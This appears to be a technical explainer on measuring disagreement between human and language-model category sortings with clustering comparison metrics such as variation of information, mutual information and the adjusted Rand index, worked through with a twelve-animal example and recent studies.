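# Measuring disagreement between human and model categories with clustering comparison metrics

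## Two sortings of the same items and the table that compares them

Clustering comparison metrics measure how much two groupings of the same items differ. Statisticians and computer scientists devised them to check clustering algorithms, which divide data into groups without labelled examples. Researchers now also use them to compare the categories people use with those extracted from an AI model. The best-known metrics are the variation of information, the adjusted Rand index and a family of scores based on mutual information. All of them are calculated from the same small table of counts.

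Suppose some people sort twelve animals into three groups, which they call furry animals, birds and sea animals. An experimenter asks a language model to group the same twelve names, and the model labels its groups with numbers or with names of its own. We want a single number that measures how much the two sortings differ. We will use three invented models as test cases.

| Sorting | Groups |
|---|---|
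| People | dog, horse, mouse, bat / robin, finch, eagle, penguin / salmon, tuna, shark, dolphin |
| Model S | dog, horse / mouse, bat / robin, finch / eagle, penguin / salmon, tuna / shark, dolphin |
| Model L | dog, horse, mouse, bat, robin, finch, eagle, penguin / salmon, tuna, shark, dolphin |
| Model X | dog, horse, mouse, dolphin / robin, finch, eagle, bat / salmon, tuna, shark, penguin |

Model S splits each human group into two pairs. Model L merges the furry animals and the birds into one group. Model X keeps three groups of four but moves one animal from each group to the next. The bat joins the birds, the penguin joins the sea animals, and the dolphin joins the dog, the horse and the mouse.

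Splitting and lumping both occur in practice. *Card Sorting Simulator* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2025) compared language models with 1,399 people across 28 card-sorting studies, in which website designers ask people to group the contents of a site. The data came from UXtweak, a card-sorting firm where two of the three authors work. In a study about finance, the model made one large category, "Financial operations", where people had made several smaller ones. Elsewhere, the models grouped a few cards by a narrow criterion, while people spread them over broader groups.

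Differences of this kind matter for AI because people write instructions, rules and evaluations in human categories. The US Supreme Court, for example, once ruled that a tomato is a vegetable for tax purposes because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words. If a system were told to feed the birds and used Model X's groups, it would feed the bat and skip the penguin. With Model L's groups, it would have no separate category for birds, only one that also includes the dog. Model S's groups would work as long as the system treated two of them as one.

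*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The earlier *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) formally analyzes inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers what a person wants from what the person does, and shows that ignoring the person's concepts can make the inferred values systematically wrong. A sorting task samples only part of a model's concepts, so a model that groups robins with dogs in one sorting may well tell them apart in another task.

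### Why accuracy and kappa do not apply

Agreement is easy to measure when both sortings use the same named categories. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) had models assign prompts to one of eight lettered task categories and counted how often the letter matched the reference. Agreement ranged from 46% for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 86% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Such a percentage doesn't correct for matches expected by chance, and the usual remedy is Cohen's kappa. *Measurement in Health and Disease* defines kappa as (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance.

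Accuracy and kappa both require knowing which category on one side corresponds to which on the other, and a free sorting does not provide that. If the people's groups are numbered 1, 2 and 3 and Model X's groups are numbered in the order of the table above, nine of the twelve animals have the same number on both sides, so accuracy is 75% and kappa is 0.625. Shifting Model X's numbers round by one place lowers accuracy to 25% and kappa to −0.125. Shifting them once more leaves no matches, so accuracy is zero and kappa is −0.5. The groups contain the same animals throughout. *Normalised Clustering Accuracy* (Gagolewski, 2022) gives an example in which two groupings of nine points are identical except for their numbering, and plain accuracy is zero.

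Category names can't be relied on to match two sortings when each side makes up its own. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) had a human researcher and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each sort the same interview remarks by disabled students into themes. Each produced five themes. The researcher's included "Power dynamics" and "Effort requirements", and the model's included "Navigating the Robot's Embodied Presence". Nobody can say in advance which themes should be paired, and some have no counterpart. For example, the remarks that the researcher filed under power dynamics were split fairly evenly among three of the model's themes. For this comparison, Markelius and colleagues therefore ignored the theme names and looked only at which remarks were grouped together. The adjusted mutual information was 0.231,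 on a scale where identical groupings score 1 and chance agreement scores about 0. They measured separately how close the theme names were in meaning.

Accuracy is a poor measure when the two sides have different numbers of groups, even if each human group is first paired one to one with the model group that fits it best. Under the best pairing, Model X matches on 9 of the 12 animals, Model L on 8 and Model S on 6. Model S therefore seems the least human of the three, even though it never puts together two animals that people kept apart. Three of its six groups have no partner, so every animal in them counts as a mistake. Kuric and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier study by Sauro and colleagues (2024), who found that ChatGPT and 200 shoppers agreed on 68% of product placements but had to assume that the two sets of categories corresponded one to one.

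Pairing groups also discards information when both sortings have the same number of groups. *Comparing Clusterings* (Wagner and Wagner, 2007) repeats an example that starts with several groups of equal size and moves a fixed fraction of each, less than half, to other groups. In one version, all the items moved from a group go to the same neighbouring group. In the other, they are spread evenly over all the other groups. Spreading the items disrupts the original grouping more, but measures that use only the best-matching overlaps give both versions the same score.

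### Partitions and the overlap table

A partition divides a set of items into non-empty groups so that every item is in exactly one group. Here, A is the human partition and B is the model's. The groups have no built-in order, so renumbering them doesn't change the partition, and a sound measure must give the same result however they are numbered.

The overlap table (often called a contingency table or a confusion matrix) has one row for each group of A and one column for each group of B. The cell in row i and column j holds nᵢⱼ, the number of items in both groups. Each entry below is one row of the overlap table comparing a model's groups with the people's groups.

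| Human group | Model S, 6 columns | Model L, 2 columns | Model X, 3 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, horse, mouse, bat | 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| robin, finch, eagle, penguin | 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 3, 1 |
| salmon, tuna, shark, dolphin | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 4 | 1, 0, 3 |

Renaming or renumbering a group only changes the position of its row or column in the table. Any formula that sums a quantity over all the cells, regardless of their order, therefore gives the same result whatever the groups are called.

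B is a refinement of A if every group of B lies inside one group of A. In the overlap table, this means that each column has only one non-zero cell. Model S's partition is a refinement of the human one. For Model L, each row has only one non-zero cell, so the human partition refines the model's. For Model X, neither partition refines the other. The model and the people each group together some animals that the other separates, so their differences are not a matter of granularity, or how finely each divides the animals.

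Even then, the non-empty overlaps between groups of A and groups of B form a partition that refines both. This is the common refinement, which Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, calls the join and Wagner and Wagner call the product. For Model X it has six groups: dog, horse and mouse; the bat alone; robin, finch and eagle; the penguin alone; salmon, tuna and shark; and the dolphin alone. For Model S the common refinement is Model S's own partition, and for Model L it is the human partition.

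Two extreme partitions bound all the others. "Everything in one group" gives an overlap table with a single column, 4, 4, 4, and every partition refines it. "Every item alone" gives twelve columns with a single 1 in each, and it refines every partition. Neither contains any information about animals, so both are useful for testing a measure. If a measure gives a model credit for either one, it is measuring something other than shared categories.

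### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Several of the measures treat a partition as a source of uncertainty. Pick one of the twelve animals at random, with equal chances for each. The entropy H(A) is the average number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, that it takes to say which group of A the animal is in. If pᵢ is the share of items in group i, then

H(A) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The people's three groups each hold a third of the animals, so H(A) = log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. For "everything in one group" the entropy is 0, since there is nothing to find out. For "every item alone" it is log₂ 12 = 3.585 bits, the most that twelve items allow. (Wagner and Wagner give zero for both extremes, but that is a slip: their own formula yields zero only for the single group.)

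Now suppose someone reveals the animal's group in the model's partition. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the number of bits still needed, on average, to name its human group. Writing n for the number of items and bⱼ for the total of column j,

H(A|B) = −Σ (nᵢⱼ/n) log₂ (nᵢⱼ/bⱼ),

where the sum runs over all non-empty cells. Take Model X. Whichever of its groups the animal is in, three of the four members come from one human group and the fourth from another. The remaining uncertainty is the same in all three columns, −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼, which makes H(A|B) = 0.811 bits.

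Mutual information is the saving:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

For Model X, the mutual information is 1.585 − 0.811 = 0.774 bits, so knowing an item's model group removes a little under half of the uncertainty about its human group. Knowing the human group removes the same number of bits of uncertainty about the model group, because I(A;B) = I(B;A), although the two conditional entropies can differ.

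Mutual information alone is not an adequate score because it doesn't penalize a model for dividing items too finely. Each of Model S's groups lies inside one human group, so knowing an item's model group tells us its human group. H(A|B) is therefore zero, and the mutual information is the full 1.585 bits, the same as for a perfect copy of the human partition. "Every item alone" also gets 1.585 bits. The opposite conditional entropy, H(B|A), does reflect the extra divisions, and the measures differ largely in how they account for it.

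### A tool made for a different job

The measures come from what Meilă calls external evaluation, in which researchers run a clustering algorithm on data that already has a "gold standard" grouping and check how close the output comes to it. Wagner and Wagner trace the Rand index, one of the oldest of these measures, to ordinary classification tests, which count correctly classified items. Rand counted correctly classified pairs of items instead. External evaluation treats the reference grouping as correct by definition. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (2026) states the assumption that the reference classes capture all the meaningful structure and that any further subdivision is unnecessary complexity. Under that assumption, Model S has made three unnecessary splits.

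Researchers who study language models use almost the same procedure. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments and collected their embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a model represents a word) from more than 40 models. They grouped the embeddings with a standard clustering algorithm and scored the result against the human categories. The average adjusted mutual information was about 0.45 for embeddings from the models' input layers, which ignore context. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the same clustering analysis and reports values typically around 0.1, also for embeddings that ignore context. The gap suggests that the score depends heavily on the choice of models and the way the groups are extracted. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) applies the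 same measure to emotion labels and warns that a model's representations may still contain the label information even when they cluster poorly by label.

The status of the reference does not carry over, because the human sorting is not the only correct one. Twelve animals can be partitioned in 4,213,597 ways, and the people in the example could have sorted by diet or by size and been just as right. Gagolewski concedes this even for algorithms, remarking that two different groupings of one small test dataset were both meaningful. People also differ from one another. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that two Americans picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree on questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin.

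Model X groups the dolphin with the dog and the horse, as any zoologist would, while the people grouped it with the fish. Model X also groups the bat with the birds, which the people correctly did not. The overlap table records each disagreement as one animal out of place, so no formula computed from the table can show that the model is right about the dolphin and wrong about the bat.

The choice of measure also depends on whether one partition serves as the reference. Gagolewski does not require a score to stay the same when the two partitions are swapped, because one of them is the fixed reference in that work. Meilă does require this, which is natural for a distance when neither partition is the truth. However, a single symmetric score cannot show which partition is finer, so that comparison requires the two conditional entropies.

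## Getting a partition from people and from a model

Before building an overlap table, a researcher has to extract one partition from people and another from the language model. The extraction method can change the score more than switching models does, so it deserves as much care as the choice of measure.

### Sortings from people

Free sorting is the most direct way to get a partition from people. Each person receives the items, usually on cards, and makes whatever groups seem natural. Website designers call this open card sorting. In closed sorting the researcher supplies the categories, and in hybrid sorting people may use the supplied categories or make their own. Closed sorting gives people and the model the same category names, so accuracy and kappa can be used. But the researcher decides how many groups there are and what they are about. For example, someone given boxes marked "furry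 animals", "birds" and "sea animals" can't show that they would have put the penguin in its own group.

Psychologists often collect ratings instead, asking people whether an item belongs to a category or how good an example of it the item is. Cutting these ratings at a threshold may not produce a partition. Suppose 60% of people accept the dolphin as a fish and 55% accept it as a mammal. With a threshold of 50%, the dolphin is in both groups, and with 70% it is in neither. Assigning each item to its highest-rated category does produce a partition, but it treats a near tie the same as unanimous agreement.

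A study with many sorters also needs a way to combine their partitions. The usual tool is a matrix with a row and a column for every item, in which each cell gives the share of people who put that pair in the same group. Taking a majority vote on each pair can produce contradictory results. Suppose three people sort a mouse, a bat and a robin. One puts the mouse with the bat because both are furry, one puts the bat with the robin because both fly, and one puts all three together as land animals. Two of the three people pair the mouse with the bat and two pair the bat with the robin, but only one pairs the mouse with the robin, so no partition can satisfy all three majorities.

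Researchers therefore run a clustering algorithm on the matrix. Kuric and colleagues first placed the cards in a space where cards that people often grouped together are close to each other. They then divided that space into clusters, and stopped adding clusters when another one no longer made them much tighter. This procedure can change how fine the human partition looks. Participants in the 28 studies made about 6.4 categories each on average, while the pooled partitions had a median of eight.

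Pooling also assumes that people sort the items in similar ways, which depends on the items. In *HUME* (2025), a comparison of people with embedding models, two annotators grouped the same 30 items in each of several tasks. Their adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones, was 0.91 for texts about cities, 0.42 for Reddit discussions and −0.001 for academic papers. The two annotators therefore had no shared partition of the papers for a model to match. The best model still scored 84.6% on the papers against the benchmark's own labels, while people scored 49.2%, so the labels that come with a dataset can be a poor substitute for people's own groupings.

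### Asking a model for groups

The equivalent of free sorting for a model is to give it the list and ask for groups. The wording of the request matters a great deal. When Kuric and colleagues asked GPT-4o to play individual participants and pooled its answers, the ARI with the human partition averaged 0.10. In 5 of the 28 studies, the simulated participants all sorted the cards identically, and in the rest they were too noisy to be useful. When GPT-4o was asked instead for one set of categories reflecting the whole sample, the average rose to 0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 scored between 0.41 and 0.48 on the same request, so changing the model mattered much less than changing the request.

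Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the processing, because the researchers pooled and clustered the human sortings before the comparison but used the model's single set of categories directly. The models' answers also need checking, because they sometimes left out cards or used one twice, and occasionally included a false statement that every card was there. The researchers had to rerun about 17% of the prompts.

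A prompt can also fix the granularity in advance. For example, *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) prompts Gemini 3 Pro to sort a list of city names into 8 to 12 categories of roughly balanced size. Perfectly balanced groups in that range have an entropy between log₂ 8 = 3 bits and log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits, whatever the cities are. That is fine for a study of models' preferences, but it would spoil a comparison of how finely people and models divide things.

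Ratings are a third option, and they also work with models that can only be prompted. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) gave people and eight language models the same instructions to appraise scenarios in the first person. The scenarios covered 15 emotions, and the appraisals covered 17 dimensions, each a separate question about the situation. Compared with people's ratings, the models' ratings were more alike for different instances of one emotion and less alike for different emotions. Turning both sets of ratings into partitions would erase this difference, because the boundaries in both would be equally sharp.

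### Clustering a model's embeddings

A researcher with access to a model's internal vectors can cluster them instead of asking the model for groups. The standard algorithm is k-means, which starts from K provisional centres and assigns every item to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its items and repeats both steps until no item changes group.

The researcher has to make several decisions before running k-means. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word). The input layer's vectors, called static embeddings, are the same in every context, but those of later layers depend on the surrounding text. The researcher therefore has to choose a layer and, if it is a later one, supply a sentence containing the word. If "penguin" consists of more than one token, the researcher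 also has to pool the tokens' vectors into one, for instance by averaging them or taking the last. K, the number of groups, has to be set too, because k-means requires it in advance.

The choice of clustering algorithm can also reverse a result. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, clustered the vectors of 68 words that children learn early, from six categories such as animals, food and clothing, with K set to 6 throughout. With k-means, a model trained on speech sounds with phrase boundaries marked had a higher ARI than a model trained on ordinary spelling (0.637 against 0.576). With Ward's method, which starts from single items and repeatedly merges whichever two groups add the least spread, the spelling model had the higher ARI on the same vectors (0.717 against 0.530). *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital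 Twins* (2026) compares groupings derived from Claude 3.5 Haiku with human ones, using four algorithms that find densely connected groups in a network. It applies each algorithm to both the human and the model data, yet on one of its lexicons the ARI ranges from 0.21 to 0.46 depending on the algorithm.

Some algorithms don't need K. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) uses one that counts each statistically reliable peak in the density of points as a cluster. It applies the algorithm to Llama 3 8B's embeddings of 9,181 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. When the model read each question alone, there were fewer than 40 clusters, and their ARI with the subjects stayed below 0.27. When five worked examples preceded the question, the early half of the network had 60 to 70 clusters and the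 ARI reached 0.82. The examples were relevant to the question, so part of the gain may come from extra text about the subject. The same weights produced two very different partitions, so a description of the categories in the model's embeddings needs to include what else was in the prompt.

### The most extensive embedding comparison

The study by Shani and colleagues combines most of these choices. Its 1,049 items come from three datasets: 48 items in 8 categories from Eleanor Rosch's 1973 work, 552 in 10 categories from her 1975 work, and 449 in 18 categories from a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. These add up to 36 categories, although the paper's total is 34.

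In those experiments, psychologists chose the categories and participants rated how well the items fitted them, but no one sorted the whole collection. The human partition is therefore the experimenters' lists, including the items that participants rated as poor examples. Rosch's 1973 list of birds, for example, includes the bat as an atypical member. On these data, Model X's placement of the bat with the robin would count as agreement with people, and a model that separated them would lose points.

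Shani and colleagues used models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. They took each word's static embedding and its vector from every later layer, placing the word in the sentence "This is a {word}." for the later layers. They averaged over the word's tokens after testing four ways of pooling and eight sentence templates on eight models. They then ran k-means with K equal to the number of human categories and scored the result by adjusted mutual information (AMI).

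The mean AMI rose from about 0.45 for static embeddings to about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole passage at once, while most current language models are decoders, which predict the next token. Agreement with typicality ratings, which a partition cannot represent, was much weaker. For most models, the correlation between an item's rated typicality and its closeness to the category name was below 0.2.

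Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress their categories more aggressively than people do. They base this on a score that adds the entropy of the groups to the average squared distance between each item and the centre of its group. Clusters from every model got lower, and therefore better, scores than the human categories. But k-means, which produced the model clusters, is designed to reduce that squared distance in the model's own embedding space. This gives its clusters an advantage over any grouping from elsewhere, so the result is weak evidence about how people and models think.

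Setting K to the human count also affects the AMI, because it hides differences in granularity. Suppose Model S's embeddings form six tight pairs of animals. With K at 3, k-means has to merge pairs. If it joins the dog and horse with the mouse and bat, and merges the birds and the sea animals in the same way, the result is the human partition and a perfect score. Model L's embeddings form two large clusters, so k-means would need a third, and might well find it by separating the furry animals from the birds. Both models would then appear to share the human categories, although the analysis tests only whether a model's embeddings can yield those categories once someone has supplied their number, which is a reasonable but narrower question.

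Reporting the best layer's score inflates the result further, because the human labels help to pick the partition that is then compared with them. If 32 layers were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the best score would be about two standard deviations above the true value on average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is probably smaller. A researcher can avoid it by choosing the layer on some of the categories and reporting the score on the rest. Fixing one layer for every model does not solve the problem, because the best layer changes. In OLMo-7B, a model with public training checkpoints, it shifted from layer 29 to layer 23 during training.

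The method also excludes the models that most people use. Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their developers don't release the embeddings. Researchers can still ask these models for groups or ratings, but this measures what a model writes, which may not match the geometry of its internal vectors.

### Why a second study found 0.1

*Beyond a Bag of Features* uses the same dataset, sentence template and averaging over tokens. Its static embeddings score only about 0.1, but at their best layers its eight models score between 0.30 and 0.49, much closer to 0.55. Gemma 3 1B scores 0.12 with static embeddings and 0.49 at its best layer, a fourfold difference that comes from the choice of layer together with the short sentence that goes with it.

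That study mainly tested sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a short list of active features. Many researchers hope that these features correspond to concepts people would recognize. If so, two words that share many active features should tend to belong to the same human category. Clustering words by shared features generally did no better than clustering their ordinary vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best AMI fell from 0.43 with ordinary vectors to 0.30 with shared features. Gemma 3 27B was an exception, where some autoencoders raised the best AMI from 0.40 to 0.44.

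Several differences between the studies could contribute to the gap in the static scores:

| Choice | Shani and colleagues | *Beyond a Bag of Features* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 40, mostly decoders, with some encoders and older word vectors | Eight decoders, five of them Gemma 3 |
| Algorithm | K-means | K-medoids on cosine distance, which uses actual items as centres |
| Items | Scores for each of the three datasets, then averages | All items clustered together |
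| Pooling | Average over the word's tokens | The same |

Including the encoders and older word vectors in the average can't explain the difference. They score higher, but there are too few of them to raise an average over more than 40 models from 0.1 to 0.45. Clustering all the items together is harder in one respect, since categories such as birds and fruit recur across the three datasets and the algorithm has to separate many more groups. Neither paper isolates the effect of clustering the items together or of the algorithm.

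The most likely explanation is that the main text of the paper by Shani and colleagues doesn't match its own appendix. The appendix lists static scores for 33 models on each dataset. The highest AMI is 0.29, most are below 0.15, and BERT-large gets between 0.16 and 0.27. Too few models are missing from the list to raise the average to the main text's 0.45, even if they all had perfect scores. *Beyond a Bag of Features* describes its static result as consistent with the earlier study, which is true of the appendix but not of the main text. The appendix also has an error, because its column for normalized mutual information contains negative numbers and that score can't be negative. It isn't clear from the papers which figure is right. Until someone reruns the analysis, a static AMI near 0.1 for decoder models looks safer than 0.45, because both the appendix and an independent replication support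 it.

### What to record

Most of this confusion would be easy to resolve if researchers fully reported how they obtained each partition. That account would start with the exact list of items, its language and any ambiguous words. "Bat", for example, is also a piece of sports equipment, and its static embedding covers both meanings. Language matters too, because when Shani and colleagues translated their items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models agreed better with the human categories, a trend that was absent in English.

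The record should include the exact instructions given to people and to models, including any limit on the number or size of groups. It should also include the rule for pooling people's answers, the threshold for any ratings, and the number of answers the researchers rejected or corrected. If the data have several levels, the record should include the level used. For example, Markelius and colleagues labelled each interview remark with a theme and a subtheme, which gives two human partitions of the same remarks and two from the model.

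For embeddings, a reader needs to know the model version, the surrounding text, the pooling rule, the layer and how the researchers chose it, the clustering algorithm and its distance, and the value of K and where it came from. Reporting the score for several values of K and for all layers also helps, because a single score doesn't show whether the agreement depends on one favourable setting.

Seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices, matter in clustering, prompting and training. K-means can produce different partitions from different starting centres, although Shani and colleagues found their AMI very stable across clustering seeds. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. When Kuric and colleagues ran their request for a single set of categories four times, GPT-4o's ARI had an average standard deviation of 0.05 within a study, almost as large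 as the gap between their best and worst models. Training is random too, and repeating it takes a lot of computing. Ku and Pierrehumbert trained each of their models once, so a second training run might rank them differently, just as the switch from k-means to Ward's method did.

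## Variation of information and the axioms that single it out

Once a researcher has both partitions, the simplest information-based distance between them is the sum of the two conditional entropies. This is the variation of information, or VI:

VI(A,B) = H(A|B) + H(B|A) = H(A) + H(B) − 2 I(A;B).

The first term is the uncertainty about the human groups that remains once the model's groups are known, and the second is the reverse. Meilă (2003) proposed VI for comparing clusterings in *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information*, though the mathematician Vladimir Rokhlin had used the same distance decades earlier. Meilă describes it as the information lost plus the information gained in changing from one clustering to the other.

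| Sorting | Bits to name the human group | Bits to name the model group | VI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model L | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Model X | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1.623 |

(The last row adds up to 1.623 before rounding.)

The first two values can be read as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find an animal's group. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird needs one question to find its group in Model S, namely whether it is a robin or a finch. The same holds for the other human groups, so the average is one bit. With Model L, someone who knows that an animal is in the large group needs one question to learn whether it is furry or a bird. Eight of the twelve animals are in that group and the other four need no question, so the average is 8/12 = 0.667 bits.

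Model X's 0.811 is less literal, because nobody can ask 0.811 of a question. But encoding the answers for a long list of such animals together could bring the average per animal close to that figure.

These values use base-2 logarithms. Meilă's course slides, *Lecture II* (2022), use natural logarithms, which would change Model X's value from 1.623 to 1.125. A reader therefore needs to know the base before comparing published values.

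### VI as a distance

VI is zero only if each partition determines the other, which makes them identical as long as every item has some weight. It is also symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality. For any third partition C,

VI(A,C) ≤ VI(A,B) + VI(B,C).

Someone who knows an item's group in C can find its group in A by first finding its group in B, which takes H(B|C) bits, and then going from B to A, which takes at most H(A|B) more. This can't take fewer bits than the best direct method, so H(A|C) ≤ H(A|B) + H(B|C). Swapping A and C gives a second inequality, and adding the two proves the triangle inequality for variation of information.

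So if two models each lie within 0.3 bits of the human partition, they are at most 0.6 bits from each other. Models S and L are as far apart as this kind of bound allows. The distance between them is 1.667 bits, which is the sum of their distances from the human partition (1.000 + 0.667), so the human partition lies on a straight line between them. Mutual information is not a metric, although Wagner and Wagner call it one. A perfect copy of the human partition has a mutual information of 1.585 bits with the original, whereas a metric would give zero.

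VI can't exceed log n, which is 3.585 bits for twelve animals. Putting all the items in one group and putting each item in its own group give two partitions that are exactly that far apart. If neither partition has more than K groups, VI also can't exceed 2 log K, because it is at most H(A) + H(B) and neither entropy is above log K. For three groups each, this limit is 3.170 bits. Two partitions reach 2 log K only if all their overlaps are the same size, which requires n to be a multiple of K². When K is larger than the square root of n, log n is the smaller of the two limits.

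The smallest possible distance between two different partitions is 2/n bits, or 0.167 bits for twelve animals. Splitting a pair into two single items produces this distance. The human partition has no pairs to split, so its nearest neighbour, which separates one animal from its group, is 0.270 bits away.

### Five axioms

In 2005, Meilă asked which properties together distinguish VI from every other distance between partitions. The answer uses the lattice of partitions, a network of all the ways to divide a set into groups. The partition with every item in one group is at the top, and the partition with every item alone is at the bottom. A line joins two partitions if splitting one group in two turns the first into the second.

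Any partition can be turned into any other by a series of splits and merges, so one way to define a distance is to assign each step a length and find the shortest path. *Centered Partition Process* (2019) explains that this distance is VI if the length of a step is the amount by which it changes the entropy. The shortest path from the human partition to Model X's splits off the bat, the penguin and the dolphin, and then merges each into its new group. Each of the six steps has a length of 0.270 bits, for a total of 1.623.

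The shortest route depends on how the steps are weighted. If every step had the same weight, the shortest route would merge all the animals into one group and then split that group into Model X's three, which takes only four steps. Rossi (2015), in *Weighted paths between partitions*, studies families of distances built on this lattice.

The axioms in the table state these ideas precisely. "One" is the clustering that puts all items in one group, "Alone" is the clustering that puts each item in its own group, and R is the common refinement of A and B.

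| Axiom | In symbols | Check on the animals |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | d(A,B) = d(B,A) | Model X is as far from the people as they are from it |
| Additivity under refinement | d(One,A) + d(A,Alone) = d(One,Alone) | 1.585 + 2.000 = 3.585 |
| Additivity through the common refinement | d(A,B) = d(A,R) + d(R,B) | For Model X, 0.811 + 0.811 = 1.623 |
| Convex additivity | If B refines A, d(A,B) = Σ (aᵢ/n) d(Oneᵢ,Bᵢ) | For Model S, ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 1 = 1 |
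| Scale | d(One, K equal groups) = log K | For the people's three groups, log₂ 3 = 1.585 |

In the fourth row, aᵢ is the number of items in group i of A, Oneᵢ is that group left whole, and Bᵢ is the way B divides it. The axiom makes the total distance an average of the distances within the groups, weighted by group size. Model S divides each human group in half, so the distance within each group is one bit, and the average is also one bit.

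The third row follows from the entropies. The people's partition and Model X's each have an entropy of 1.585 bits, and their common refinement has 2.396 bits, so each partition is 0.811 bits from the refinement.

### Why only VI satisfies all five

The proof is short enough to follow in full. Start with the distance from A to "every item alone". Within a group of aᵢ items, this is the distance between one group and aᵢ equal groups, which the scale axiom sets at log aᵢ. Averaging over the groups by convex additivity gives

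d(A,Alone) = Σ (aᵢ/n) log aᵢ = log n − H(A).

The scale axiom also gives the distance from top to bottom, which is log n. Additivity under refinement then leaves d(One,A) = H(A), so entropy follows from the axioms without being assumed.

The distance from A to the common refinement R is H(B|A), the average entropy of B within the groups of A, weighted by group size. Likewise, the distance from B to R is H(A|B). By the third axiom, the distance between A and B is the sum of these two, which is VI. The triangle inequality follows from the axioms, though it is not one of them.

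Meilă also proved a stronger version that doesn't assume the logarithm. It replaces the scale axiom with the requirement that the distance from one group to K equal groups is some function h(K) that never falls as K grows and doesn't depend on the number of items. The other axioms then force h(KM) = h(K) + h(M) for all whole numbers K and M, so for the animals h(12) = h(3) + h(4). The only functions of this kind are multiples of the logarithm, so the distance must be VI in some unit.

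Because the logarithm grows without limit, no distance that is symmetric, independent of the number of items and non-decreasing in this sense can simultaneously be aligned with the lattice (the second and third axioms), convexly additive and bounded. A researcher who wants scores between 0 and 1 therefore has to give up at least one of the other properties.

Dividing VI by log n puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 but makes it depend on the number of items sorted. Model X's score becomes 0.453. If each animal is replaced with two of its kind, sorted as before, VI stays at 1.623 bits but the rescaled score falls to 0.354, even though the categories have not changed. Wade and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, note more generally that VI loses some of its desirable properties when it is normalized or corrected for chance. They use unmodified VI to choose one representative partition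 from the many that are plausible under a statistical model.

Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, reached a related result by asking how to measure the information lost in processes that can merge outcomes, such as merging eagles and penguins into "birds". They required the losses from successive stages to add up to the total loss. If a coin decides between two processes, the loss must be the average of their losses, weighted by the coin's odds. A small change in the probabilities must change the loss only slightly. The only measure that meets these conditions is the fall in entropy, up to a choice of unit. This is good support for measuring each half of VI in bits. But the theorem covers only one direction at a time, so it gives no reason to add the two halves with equal weight.

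### Distances that follow from other axioms

Several older distances satisfy some of the axioms and break others. The Mirkin metric, scaled so that it doesn't depend on the number of items, is

(Σ aᵢ² + Σ bⱼ² − 2 Σ nᵢⱼ²) / n².

The Mirkin metric counts the pairs that one partition groups together and the other separates, and it carries the same information as the unadjusted Rand index. It satisfies the first three axioms but changes the scale from log K to 1 − 1/K and weights each group by the square of its share of the items. Meilă proved that no distance can use this new scale and satisfy the other four axioms unchanged. For a human partition with three groups of four animals, combining those axioms with the new scale gives a distance of 2/12 from a single group, but the scale requires 2/3.

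Because the Mirkin metric uses squared weights, adding a second disagreement of the same size can make people and a model look more alike. Suppose that people and Model X also sort twelve tools, with the same pattern of disagreement as for the animals, and neither ever puts a tool with an animal. For the 24 items together, VI is still 1.623 bits, but the Mirkin metric falls from 0.250 to 0.125.

Van Dongen (2000), in *Performance Criteria for Graph Clustering and Markov Cluster Experiments*, needed a way to compare clusterings of the same network and built a metric from best overlaps. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is

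1 − (Σᵢ maxⱼ nᵢⱼ + Σⱼ maxᵢ nᵢⱼ) / 2n.

Like variation of information (VI), the van Dongen metric is symmetric and convexly additive, and it equals the sum of the two partitions' distances to their common refinement. Unlike VI, it isn't additive under refinement. To single it out, Meilă had to replace that axiom and the one that sets VI's scale with a rule that the distance from the one-group partition to any partition A depends only on the size of A's largest group.

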